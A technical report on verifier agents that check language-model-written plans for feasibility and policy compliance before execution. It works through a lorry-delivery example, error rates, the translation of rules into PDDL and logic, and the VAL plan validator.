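# Verifier agents that check AI-generated plans for feasibility and compliance before execution

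## What a plan verifier does and how its errors are counted

A plan verifier reads a plan written by an AI planner and decides whether it may go ahead, before any step is carried out. The verifier can be a fixed program, a trained model, or an agent that combines the two. The planner today is usually a large language model that can also call software tools to look up bookings, pay refunds or dispatch vehicles. Checking the plan first is useful because many of these actions are hard to undo, and a model that writes fluent text can still leave out a step or break a rule.

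A plan here means a sequence of actions, or a branching set of them, that the planner proposes and nobody has yet executed. It is *feasible* if it will work from the starting situation and reach its goal. It is *compliant* if it breaks none of the rules that apply to it, whether from company policy or the law. A valid plan is both. A plan can easily have one property without the other. For example, an airline's booking system may let an agent cancel a ticket after the passenger has flown the first leg, even though the airline's policy forbids it. A delivery plan that keeps the lorry in the depot breaks no traffic laws, but it doesn't reach its goal because nothing is delivered.

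### A lorry with two deliveries

One small plan serves as the example throughout. A haulage company asks a planner to deliver goods to customers A and B in a single trip, with one lorry and one driver. The lorry stands loaded at the depot, and customer B closes at 13:30. The planner proposes this:

| Step | Action | Start | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from the depot to customer A | 08:00 | 2 h 30 | 10:30 |
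| 2 | Unload at customer A | 10:30 | 30 min | 11:00 |
| 3 | Drive from customer A to customer B | 11:00 | 2 h 15 | 13:15 |

The table omits B's closing time, which is a fact about the situation, and the limit on a driver's hours, which is a rule, so it is not enough to determine whether the plan is valid. A verifier therefore needs four inputs: the task, the plan, the rules and the facts.

### Planner, verifier and executor

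A planner proposes a plan, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and an executor carries out the accepted plans. One model can fill more than one of these distinct roles. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for agents that handle requests such as airline cancellations. In its worked example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the booking, calculates how many hours ago the customer made it, cancels if that was 24 hours ago or less, and otherwise refuses. The policy also requires a check that the customer has not yet flown any of the flights. The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it before any tool runs.

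The planner did not know the number of hours when it wrote that plan. This is common, which is why plans branch, and the verifier has to show that the plan is acceptable whichever value comes back. He et al. check that every tool call meets the tool's precondition (what has to be true before the action), that the plan never gets stuck, and that every possible run obeys the policy. The first two checks concern feasibility but do not establish it, because a run may also end in a state that means "cannot proceed safely". A plan can therefore pass all three checks and end in a refusal, without the cancellation the customer wanted.

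A much simpler kind of verifier is a second language model that reads the plan and gives a verdict. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, piloted teams of a planner, a verifier and an executor, and report accuracy gains of up to 9.4% over the strongest team without a verifier, at a comparable cost per task. The errors such a verifier can catch depend on its input. If it receives only the task, the list of tools and the plan, it can check a rule only if the task text or a tool description mentions it. If it were told to approve a plan whenever it is unsure, it would approve every doubtful plan.

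A rejection is more useful when it comes with reasons. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue for a loop in which a language model guesses plans and external critics test them, and they distinguish three levels of feedback: "try again" with no explanation, one fault, or all the faults. The reasons can be wrong even when the verdict is right. *When Verification Fails* (2026) reports a test on 198 graduate-level science questions in which the verifier rejected 75 wrong answers but found the actual error in only 19 of them. That is acceptable if the verifier only has to block bad answers, but not if a planner has to repair its work from the verifier's comments.

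The remaining verdict is "undecided", which arises when a checking program runs out of time or when nobody manages to translate the plan into the form the program needs. Someone has to decide in advance whether such a plan may run. The approach of He and colleagues is to let the strongest partly verified plan proceed and rely on a second safeguard during execution.

### Checks before, during and after execution

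That second safeguard is a runtime monitor, which checks each action at the moment of execution and can block it. Checking finished work is a third activity, and the literature often calls all three "verification". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and sorts them by when the check takes place: 15 before execution, 8 during it, 6 afterwards, and 9 at no defined time.

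The timing of a check determines what it can achieve. A verifier with the whole plan can reject the trip to A because of something that will go wrong at B. A monitor that checks only the next action cannot do this, because at 08:00 the next action is a lorry driving to A, which is harmless in itself. However, the monitor can use the facts as they stand at that moment, while the plan verifier had only forecasts. A check on finished work has the most information, but it can only stop a bad result from being passed on. Most of the methods that Dantas and colleagues found for use before execution need a finite workflow laid out in advance, and many agents do not work that way.

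### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier makes a *false accept* when it approves an invalid plan and a *false reject* when it refuses a valid one. Its false-accept rate is the share of invalid plans that it approves, and its false-reject rate is the share of valid plans that it refuses. In haulage, a false accept can send a lorry to a locked gate or put a driver in breach of the law. A false reject requires another round of planning, or leads to a missed delivery if the planner finds no other plan.

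The treatment of undecided plans can change these rates substantially. Suppose a verifier gets 100 invalid plans, approves 5, rejects 75 and reaches no verdict on 20. Its false-accept rate is 5% if undecided plans are blocked, 25% if they are executed, and 6.25% if evaluators drop them from the count. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses a verifier that sorts plans into valid, invalid and unknown. The paper leaves the unknowns out of its scores and reports them separately, with a warning that counting them as valid can inflate accuracy.

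Two stricter terms come from logic. A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a plan that violates its specification, meaning requirements precise enough for a program to test a plan against them. It is *complete* if it approves every plan that satisfies the specification. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) cites two examples of sound verifiers, constraint checkers and VAL, a program that validates plans in the formal language of classical planning. It expects real applications to use a collection of partial critics, each testing what it has the information to test, and to pass a plan when all of them agree. Kambhampati and colleagues apply the same rule to their "hard" critics, which test correctness, while "soft" critics assess style and preferences. Under this rule, adding a critic can only lower the number of false accepts and can only raise the number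 of false rejects.

A sound verifier approves only plans that satisfy its specification, so it can still approve a plan that fails in practice if the specification is wrong. For example, if a clerk wrongly enters B's closing time as 14:30, the verifier will approve a plan in which a lorry arrives at 14:00, after the gate has shut. This approval counts as a false accept.

Soundness is also of little use without some completeness, because a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checking programs written by language models, separately counts "all-reject" verifiers, which reject every test case of their task. *VReAct* (2026) reports a pilot study in which a language model judged plans before execution and rejected all five. The rejections may have been correct, since only 1 of the 12 pilot runs that executed a plan gave a correct answer, against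 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. But a judge that always rejects would have produced the same result, and only a batch containing some valid plans could show whether this one was discerning.

Kambhampati and colleagues use "complete" in another sense, to describe the whole loop of planner and critics. The loop is sound if the critics are, but its completeness depends on whether the planner ever proposes a plan that works, however good the critics are.

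### Which verdict is "positive"

Published figures rarely appear under these names. Most papers use the statistical terms "positive" and "negative", but they differ in which verdict counts as positive. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), a false positive is an invalid plan that the verifier approves. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which checks subtasks after their execution, similarly uses the term for a failed subtask that passes. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) instead treats erroneous actions as positives, so a false positive is a good action that the judge flagged, and "recall" is the share of errors caught. In *When Verification Fails*, a true positive is likewise a wrong answer rejected, but false positives include both correct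 answers that the verifier rejected and wrong answers that it rejected for a bad reason. *E-valuator* (2025) uses "false alarm rate" for the probability of flagging a successful run as a failure, which is a false-reject rate.

A "false positive rate of 5%" can refer to deliveries wrongly blocked in one paper and unlawful deliveries wrongly approved in another. The rest of this report therefore gives every such figure as false accepts or false rejects, whatever term the source used.

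The rate at which a verifier wrongly approves results also depends on the denominator. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tests a verifier of finished work on 229 retail tasks, of which 137 ended in an invalid result and 92 in a correct one. The verifier approved 54 of the invalid results, a false-accept rate of 39%, and rejected 16 of the correct ones, a false-reject rate of 17%. The paper's own "false-pass rate" is 21%, because it divides by all 229 tasks and leaves out six of the 54 cases in which the agent had not claimed to be finished. Of the 130 results the verifier approved, 42% were invalid.

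### How many approved plans are invalid

A dispatcher needs the last of these percentages, because lorries leave only with approved plans and it shows how many of those lorries should have stayed. The false-accept rate alone is not enough to work this out, because the result also depends on the planner.

Let *p* be the share of valid plans among those that the planner writes, *f* the false-accept rate, and *a* the share of valid plans that the verifier accepts, so that the false-reject rate is 1 − *a*. Out of *N* plans, *pN* are valid and the verifier approves *apN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are invalid and it approves *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Divide the invalid approvals by all approvals, and *N* cancels:

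share of invalid plans among approved plans = (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pa*)

For example, a verifier with *f* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.95 might receive 1,000 plans from a good planner and 1,000 from a poor one.

| | Good planner (*p* = 0.8) | Poor planner (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 800 | 300 |
| Valid plans approved | 760 | 285 |
| Invalid plans | 200 | 700 |
| Invalid plans approved | 20 | 70 |
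| Invalid share of approved plans | 20 / 780 = 2.6% | 70 / 355 = 19.7% |

The same verifier is much safer when it checks plans from the better planner, though its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is only slightly higher (94% versus 91.5%). Its rejections, however, are less reliable with the better planner. Of the 220 plans it rejected from that planner, 40 were valid (18%), compared with 15 of 645 (2%) from the poor one, so a rejection is worth rechecking when the planner is usually right.

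Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the share of approved answers that are correct (the complement of this formula) minus the solver's own accuracy. In the example, the gain is 17 points for the good planner and 50 for the poor one, but the approved plans from the poor planner are still less likely to be correct.

Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write plans for stacking blocks and check them itself, in a loop that ran until it approved a plan or had used 15 attempts. They used VAL to determine which plans were actually valid. Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid. GPT-4 approved 54 of these and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so *f* was 84%. Its verdicts filtered out very little, since 41% of the 92 approved plans were invalid, compared with 45% of all 100. When GPT-4 wrote each plan once, with no verifier, 60 of 100 were invalid,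 but the extra attempts in the loop may account for some of the improvement. The 84% probably overstates how often GPT-4 would approve an invalid plan on first reading, because the final plans were mostly ones it had already approved. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, but any verifier that accepts nearly everything leaves the share of invalid plans in a batch about the same.

The formula treats *f* as a fixed property of the verifier, but when the verifier is a trained model, *f* also depends on which model produced the work being checked. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B check solutions to mathematics problems from weaker and stronger models. Its false-accept rate was 32% for solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The likely reason is that weak models contradict themselves in their solutions, while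 strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

These results come from mathematics answers, and plans may behave differently. If they behave the same way, the better planner still has a smaller share of invalid plans among those approved, but its advantage is smaller than the formula suggests with a fixed false-accept rate. With *a* again at 0.95 and a false-accept rate of 32%, 44% of the poor planner's approved plans are invalid. A dispatcher who kept the 32% rate for the good planner would expect 7.8%, but with the true rate of 83% the share is 17.9%. A false-accept rate measured on last year's planner is therefore a poor guide to this year's, and if the new planner is better, using the old rate underestimates the share of approved plans that are invalid.

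## Writing requirements in a form that can be checked

Most requirements start as prose in a contract, a policy manual or a customer's email. A person, or increasingly a language model, has to turn that prose into a specification. If the translation is wrong, even a sound verifier will enforce the wrong requirement.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the haulage company's instructions read: "Deliver the goods to A and B in one trip. The delivery to B must be made before 13:30." The author first splits the text into clauses and names the facts each one depends on, then writes a formula or a few lines of code for each clause and tries it on some plans.

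| Clause | Facts needed | Test on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver to A and B | Which goods go to whom | The plan unloads at A and unloads at B |
| In one trip | Where the lorry starts | The lorry leaves the depot exactly once |
| B before 13:30 | Driving and unloading times | Depends on what "made" means |

A delivery may be "made" when the lorry arrives or when the goods are off it. Each reading has its own formula:

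- Arrival formula: arrival time at B < 13:30
- Unloading formula: end of unloading at B < 13:30

The proposed plan ends when the lorry reaches B, so suppose the planner adds a fourth step, unloading there from 13:15 to 13:45. The arrival formula compares 13:15 with 13:30 and accepts the plan. The unloading formula compares 13:45 with 13:30 and rejects it. Both formulas are well formed, and a sound verifier would apply either one correctly. The arrival formula is right if B's staff finish unloading any lorry already inside at 13:30, but it produces a false accept if they go home then.

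Real policies have the same problem. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services product that turns written policies into logic. One of their test documents, an airline's refund policy, offers a possible refund when departure is at least five hours late but does not make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight still qualifies. Only the airline can answer that. Some words, such as "reasonable", cannot be expressed as a formula at all.

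The language of the formula depends on the program that will read it. A solver takes logical and arithmetic constraints like the two above. A model checker takes temporal logic, with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". Classical planners and the validator VAL take the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which uses two files. The domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal.

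### How often language models translate correctly

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in verifying agents' plans, and cite a finding that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct, meaning that they described the intended task. Both figures come from the *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which covers three toy domains (stacking blocks, a robot carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles). The lower figure is for GPT-4o without any training on the task, and the upper is for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, after fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training data. The range therefore combines two results for 2024 models and is weak evidence of how current models perform.

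The benchmark is still useful because it tests whether a formula means the right thing separately from whether it parses. The model receives a description of the task and the domain file, and writes the problem file. A program then checks whether the file parses, whether some plan solves it, and whether it describes the same task as a reference file. The last check is difficult because many files can express one task; for example, one may leave out a goal fact that has to be true anyway. Zuo and colleagues turn both files into graphs of objects and facts, add to each goal every fact that must hold in all reachable goal states, and look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical.

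Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct, so about three quarters of the solvable files described the wrong task. VAL would not have detected this, because it only checks a plan against the file it is given.

The score was low partly because models often labelled objects with types that two of the three domains do not use. Accuracy rose considerably when the evaluators ignored those labels. The labels are still errors, but a simple program can find them by comparing the problem file with the domain file.

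Newer models do much better on a narrower task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Each model received a domain file, a list of objects and a goal in everyday language, and had to write only the goal in PDDL. The models got 92% to 96% of 90 goals right. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct response was to say so, but every model wrote a formula for two to four of those 45. This error is particularly bad for a verifier because it replaces the original requirement with a different one. It was more common before the prompt included examples of why a goal might be inexpressible.

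Whole problem files are harder to get right. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, let a model revise its file up to twice, using feedback from a parser, a domain checker, a planner, VAL and a second language model that compares the file with the description. They ran their main experiments with GPT-4.1-mini and added runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With all three models, the files often passed all the checks but matched the reference less consistently, especially in tasks with durations and quantities, such as the lorry plan. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because outside a few domains the comparison with the reference goes fact by fact and would fail a file that expressed the same task differently.

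*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) gives indirect evidence about a more recent model, GPT-5.4. With this model, its pipeline solved every problem in three of four sets of planning puzzles and over 90% in the fourth, so most of the translations must have been good enough to find a plan that works. But a verifier needs a more complete specification than a planner does. If the specification leaves out a rule, the planner may still happen to produce a plan that obeys it, while a verifier using the same specification won't catch violations of it.

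Planetarium also supplies a correct domain file, as do Balyo and Rosa and their colleagues. A company formalising its operations for the first time doesn't have one. *PDDLCoder* (2026) addresses this with a benchmark that withholds the preconditions and effects, so the model has to infer them, and then runs the resulting plan in a simulated environment.

### Catching a wrong translation

The simplest way to catch a missing requirement is to check that each clause of the text has a formula. If the row for "in one trip" were missing from the lorry's table, the verifier would approve a plan in which the lorry returned to the depot for a second load. An and colleagues make this review easier by splitting a policy into passages and having a language model translate each one into rules and variables, with a plain description of every variable. A program then warns about variables that no rule uses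 and rules that contradict each other.

A review of this kind can still miss exceptions, because they often appear far from the rule they modify. The airline's policy starts with a rule against refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Much later it lists special cases, including passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The model turned these into two rules, which together imply that a passenger denied boarding both is and is not entitled to a refund. Each rule matches its own clause, and the contradiction appeared only when the system checked a question about denied boarding.

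A formula can also be tested on plans whose correct verdict is already known. Both formulas for B accept a plan in which the lorry arrives at 12:00 and finishes at 12:30, and both reject one in which it arrives at 14:00. Their verdicts differ only if the lorry arrives before 13:30 and finishes after that. A solver can find such a plan by searching for one that satisfies one formula and violates the other. An and colleagues let users write their own test cases or have a solver generate them from the policy's rules. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* has a language model produce concrete examples, which a solver then checks against the formalisation. If the same model writes both the formula and the examples, it may make the same misreading in both.

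Translating the formula back into prose lets someone who can't read logic check it. An and colleagues generate this prose from fixed "if … then …" templates, because a language model might hallucinate at this step. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett automate this check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. Their system translates a statement into logic, back into prose and into logic again, and a formal tool checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the system identifies which step went wrong and tries to repair it. They tested it on Texas's transport code and its parks and wildlife code.

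Matching formulas are evidence of a faithful translation, but comparing them can't detect every misreading. For example, the model might read "the delivery to B must be made before 13:30" as a rule about arrival. Translating its formula back into prose would then give "the lorry must arrive at B before 13:30", which is no longer ambiguous, so the next translation would produce the same formula. The automatic comparison would miss the change, though a dispatcher who read the prose might notice it.

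Several independent translations of the same sentence are more likely to expose an ambiguity than a single one. When An and colleagues' system checks an answer against a policy, three language models each translate the answer into logic, and a solver compares the results. By default, the system proceeds only if all three agree. Otherwise it returns two of the competing translations and a case that fits one but not the other. For the lorry, that case would be the plan in which it arrives at 13:15 and finishes at 13:45, which the dispatcher needs to see before deciding. All three models may still choose the same wrong reading.

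The remaining defence is to check for formulas that are too easy to satisfy. The original three-step plan satisfies "Every unloading at B ends before 13:30", a plausible version of the unloading formula, because the plan includes no unloading at B. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and the remedy is to add that an unloading at B must take place.

In the extreme case, every possible plan satisfies the formula. "If the lorry arrives at B, it arrives before 13:30 or it doesn't" is an obvious example, but the fault is harder to see in a long formula with misplaced brackets. A solver can detect it by searching for a plan that violates the formula and finding that none exists. Searching for a plan that satisfies the formula detects the opposite fault, a rule that rejects every plan. Neither search would flag the rule about "every unloading at B", since some plans satisfy it and others violate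 it. Finding that problem requires a test plan with a missing delivery.

### What the defences achieve

An and colleagues tested their system on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, 377 of them valid. They checked each answer three times, giving 558 verdicts on invalid answers and 1,131 on valid ones. No human had corrected the translations of the policies into logic. For comparison, they had language models judge the answers directly.

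| Method | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, one translation | 27 of 558 (4.8%) | 814 of 1,131 (72.0%) |
| Logic, three translations that must agree | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 962 of 1,131 (85.1%) |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 of 558 (5.4%) | 765 of 1,131 (67.6%) |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 of 558 (8.8%) | 509 of 1,131 (45.0%) |

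Requiring agreement removed almost two thirds of the false accepts, but the system then refused about six of every seven valid answers. The paper reports "soundness" of over 99%, but this is the share of all verdicts that are not false accepts, which is a weaker property than logical soundness. The researchers justify the refusals by arguing that a wrong approval does real harm in a regulated industry, while a refused answer can be revised or passed to a member of staff. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a dispatcher who had to recheck six of every seven good plans would probably switch the verifier off.

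The test answers were also somewhat artificial. The researchers made most of the invalid ones by removing or changing the conditions in correct answers, and they acknowledge that real models may make other mistakes.

Human correction of the translated policy reduced both kinds of error. An and colleagues used 62 test statements to compare the automatic translation of the airline's refund policy with a version that people had revised over several hours. False accepts fell from 2 of 18 to none, and the number of valid statements approved rose from 11 of 44 to 20. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people doing the revision, so the improvement on unseen questions may be smaller. The corrected policy can be reused for every later check, so several hours of revision are easier to justify for a rule that applies to thousands of plans than for an instruction that applies to one delivery.

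### Who writes the checks

A model therefore usually writes the checks for one-off instructions, and the obvious candidate is the planner. In VeriMAP, the system in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the planner divides a task into subtasks and writes the passing criteria for each. Some criteria are Python tests and others are instructions for a language-model verifier. A cheaper model does the subtask, and its result must pass every check. After repeated failures, the planner writes a new plan.

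In the paper's example, taken from a mathematics competition, the task is to find a value of *x* that never solves an equation, whatever the value of its parameter *a*. The executing model answered −2 and 2. A generic verifier, which received only the subtask's instructions and context, approved the answer. The planner's Python test substituted both numbers into the original equation, found that −2 always solves it, and sent the answer back. The executor then gave the correct answer, 2.

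With GPT-4.1 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 40.5% of hard programming tasks and 41.2% of competition mathematics problems, while the same system with a generic verifier solved 28.4% and 29.0%. But a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same tools solved 40.8% of the mathematics problems, so VeriMAP did only slightly better there than using the stronger model throughout.

The paper reports the checks' errors as what appear to be shares of all tasks. Dividing them by the shares of wrong and right answers gives approximate error rates in the sense used here:

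| Tasks | Planner's checks: false accepts | Generic verifier: false accepts | Planner's checks: false rejects | Generic verifier: false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming | 39% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | 94% | 92% | 2% | 5% |
| Questions across documents | 97% | 84% | 6% | 18% |

These rates are for final results after several retries, so they probably overstate how often a check passes a wrong answer the first time, as with GPT-4's block-stacking plans. Even so, the planner's checks clearly beat the generic verifier only in programming, where the planner wrote about 14 executable tests per task. The checks also rejected half of the correct programs. For questions that required information from several documents, most of the checks were instructions in prose. When o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 did the planning, VeriMAP was 10 to 14 points less accurate on these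 questions than the version with a generic verifier.

The planner's checks can catch an executor's mistakes, but they are unlikely to catch the planner's own misunderstanding of the task. A planner that takes "delivery" to mean arrival will schedule the lorry to reach B at 13:15 and write a check that it arrives before 13:30. The plan passes the check, but the goods may still be on the lorry when the staff go home.

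*As You Wish*, by Zuzuárregui and Carpin, turns a farmer's spoken-style instructions into missions for a field robot and checks them before the robot moves. One agent writes the mission, and a separate agent, which doesn't see the mission, writes a temporal-logic formula from the same instructions. Both run on Claude Sonnet 4. At the start they compare only the number of tasks each has found, because sharing more biased their answers. A program then generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5, a model from another company, judges whether the examples match the instructions. If they do, the model checker SPIN searches the mission for any run that breaks the formula.

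The independent reading is useful when the instructions are ambiguous. One instruction was to take two CO2 readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two taken between them. GPT-5 rejected the example runs, and the agent that wrote the formula reconsidered its interpretation. In five attempts at each of 14 missions, the system produced a verified mission that matched the user's intent 63 times out of 70. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved 10 of them. Two of the vaguely worded missions each succeeded in only two of five attempts. The results don't show how many of the seven failures were false accepts.

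An independent author won't help if both agents misread the sentence in the same way, which is more likely when they run on the same model. GPT-5 is a safeguard against this, but it is given only examples that the formula allows. It might catch a formula that is too loose if those examples include a bad run, but it can't identify good runs that the formula forbids.

Both agents can also overlook a requirement that isn't in the instructions. One farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet. The system had the field's dimensions but still planned a row that crossed the boundary. This appears to be one of the missions that the results list as succeeding five times out of five. The formula described the sequence of planting steps but had no rule about staying inside the field, because nobody had asked for one. The system's restricted form of temporal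 logic has no "always" operator, the natural way to write such a rule, though "stay inside the field until the mission ends" would have worked. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that some constraints should apply to every mission, even if the user doesn't ask for them. For the haulage company, these would include customers' closing times and the limit on a driver's hours, which few orders mention.

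## Checking that a plan can be carried out

A program can check feasibility by simulating the plan. It tests whether the first action is possible, works out what that action changes, and then does the same for the next action. To do this it needs a model of the world, such as the two PDDL files described in the previous section.

### Tracking the state step by step

VAL is the standard program for this job. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe how they built it to check several thousand plans from an international planning competition. For a plan whose actions have no duration, the method takes a few lines:

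1. Set the current state to the initial facts.
2. Take the next action. If any of its preconditions is false in the current state, reject the plan and name the action.
3. Otherwise remove the facts that the action makes false and add the facts that it makes true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no actions remain.
5. Accept the plan if the goal holds in the final state, and reject it if not.

In symbols, the state after action *t* is

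*s*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ − facts that *a*ₜ deletes) ∪ facts that *a*ₜ adds

and the plan is valid if the preconditions of every *a*ₜ hold in *s*ₜ₋₁ and the goal holds in the last state. The program visits one state per action, so checking a plan is far cheaper than finding one, which may require a search through millions of states.

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), which uses VAL's reports to train language models, includes a report on a short faulty plan. Three blocks, a, b and c, stand on a table, and a robot hand is empty. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. The plan has three steps:

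| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up b | b is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | Yes | The hand holds b |
| 2. Stack b on c | The hand holds b; nothing is on c | Yes | b is on c; the hand is empty |
| 3. Stack a on b | The hand holds a; nothing is on b | No, the hand is empty | VAL stops |

The report lists the facts that steps 1 and 2 add and delete, followed by "Plan failed because of unsatisfied precondition in: (stack a b)" and the repair advice "Set (holding a) to true". The plan passes if the planner inserts "pick up a" before step 3.

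The advice gives the missing fact but not the action that would supply it. Howey and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right action can be as hard as planning from scratch, and that a new action may disturb later steps. VAL also stops at the first fault unless the user tells it to continue. If it continues, it has to work from a state that the plan could never have reached, so some of the later faults may be consequences of the first.

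People and language models often make mistakes when they track the effects of each step in prose. In its training prompts, *Teaching LLMs to Plan* explains what is wrong with another faulty plan and suggests a correction: pick up a, stack it on b, pick up b, stack it on c. The third step is impossible because a is by then on top of b, so VAL would have rejected the correction.

A plan can fail because a step's precondition is unmet, because the goal is not met at the end, or because a step names something that doesn't exist, such as a customer C. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), the planner receives feedback from VAL on all three kinds of fault. *GAVEL* (2026), which checks robots' plans against a graph of the objects around them, also reports violations of safety conditions.

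### Time, fuel and capacity

The lorry's plan depends on quantities as well as facts, and its actions take time. VAL splits an action with a duration into a start and an end, each with its own preconditions and effects. The model can also include conditions that must hold throughout the action, such as the tank not running dry on the road. Preconditions can also require a minimum amount of something, and effects can add to it or subtract from it.

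Customer B closes at 13:30 whatever the lorry does. PDDL can express this as a fact with a time attached, in this case that B's gate stops being open at 13:30. VAL's web page gives the example of a shop that opens at 8 and closes at 17, and VAL inserts these changes into the plan as extra steps.

To complete the example, suppose the lorry has room for 24 pallets and carries 12 for A and 10 for B. It starts with 120 litres of fuel and burns 24 litres per hour of driving. The dispatcher has asked B what "delivered" means, and B's staff will unload any lorry inside the gate by 13:30. The goal is then to have A's pallets at A and to get B's pallets through B's gate before it closes.

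| Time | Event | What the program tests | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Drive to A starts | Lorry is at the depot; 22 pallets fit into 24 places | On the road, 120 litres |
| 10:30 | Drive to A ends | Fuel never fell below zero | At A, 60 litres |
| 10:30 | Unloading starts | Lorry is at A with A's pallets | Unloading |
| 11:00 | Unloading ends | Lorry stayed at A throughout | 10 pallets left |
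| 11:00 | Drive to B starts | Lorry is at A | On the road, 60 litres |
| 13:15 | Drive to B ends | Gate is open; fuel never fell below zero | At B, 6 litres, 10 pallets |
| 13:30 | B's gate closes | Nothing | Goal already met |

Every test passes and the goal is met, so the plan is feasible as written, with 15 minutes and 6 litres to spare. Checking a toll budget as well would mean tracking one more number and adding one more test per step. The model has no rule about how long a driver may drive, so this result doesn't show whether the plan is lawful.

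VAL would reject this timetable as written because unloading starts at 10:30, exactly when the drive ends, and requires the lorry to be at A, which becomes true only when the drive ends. PDDL does not let two events coincide if one affects the other's preconditions. A gap of a few seconds between the steps fixes this, provided it is longer than VAL's tolerance, which is 0.01 of the plan's time unit by default. Software that connects a language model to VAL has to add these gaps automatically, or VAL will reject good timetables.

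Fuel falls at a steady rate here, so it is enough to test it at the end of each drive. Other quantities curve. Howey and colleagues worked on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charged from the sun while instruments drained it. The charge could dip below the safe minimum in the middle of an activity and recover before the end. One of their test conditions shows the difficulty:

*t*² − 9*t* + 14 ≥ 0, or both *t* > 1 and *t* ≤ 8, for all *t* between 0 and 10

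The quadratic, (*t* − 2)(*t* − 7), is 14 at the start and 24 at the end, but it is negative between 2 and 7. The whole condition is still satisfied because its other half holds from just after 1 up to 8. To establish this, VAL has to find every point where the curve crosses zero. When a curve is too complicated for that, a user can tell VAL to assume that the condition holds. A verdict of "valid" then depends on that assumption, which someone has to check separately.

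### How often language models' plans fail the check

In October 2026 Miró López-Feliu and colleagues published a large test of this kind, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, covering block stacking, a robot carrying balls, parcel logistics, the allocation of web traffic to servers, and hospital beds. Ten of the tasks were impossible. The models saw only a description in ordinary English, and VAL checked their plans against the hidden PDDL files. The paper's conclusion gives the number of actions needed as 2 to 30, but the shortest plans for some of the logistics tasks have up to 63.

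Each model wrote complete plans under six prompting methods, from a plain request to a search over partial plans. It also acted as an agent, one step at a time, under three designs.

| Model | Possible tasks solved, best method with a complete plan | Possible tasks solved, best agent design | Impossible tasks recognised, out of 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% | 13 |
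| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1 |

Under every prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the complete plans for possible tasks contained an action whose preconditions were false. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that ran to the end and missed the goal were much rarer, at 2.5% to 9%, but a verifier still has to check that a plan reaches the goal. When Flash-Lite answered a plain request, 18 of its 40 plans could run from start to finish, and only 10 of those reached the goal. A checker that looked only at preconditions would have approved the other eight.

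The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those 32 came from a single task in which the robot could never pick anything up. They called a possible task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

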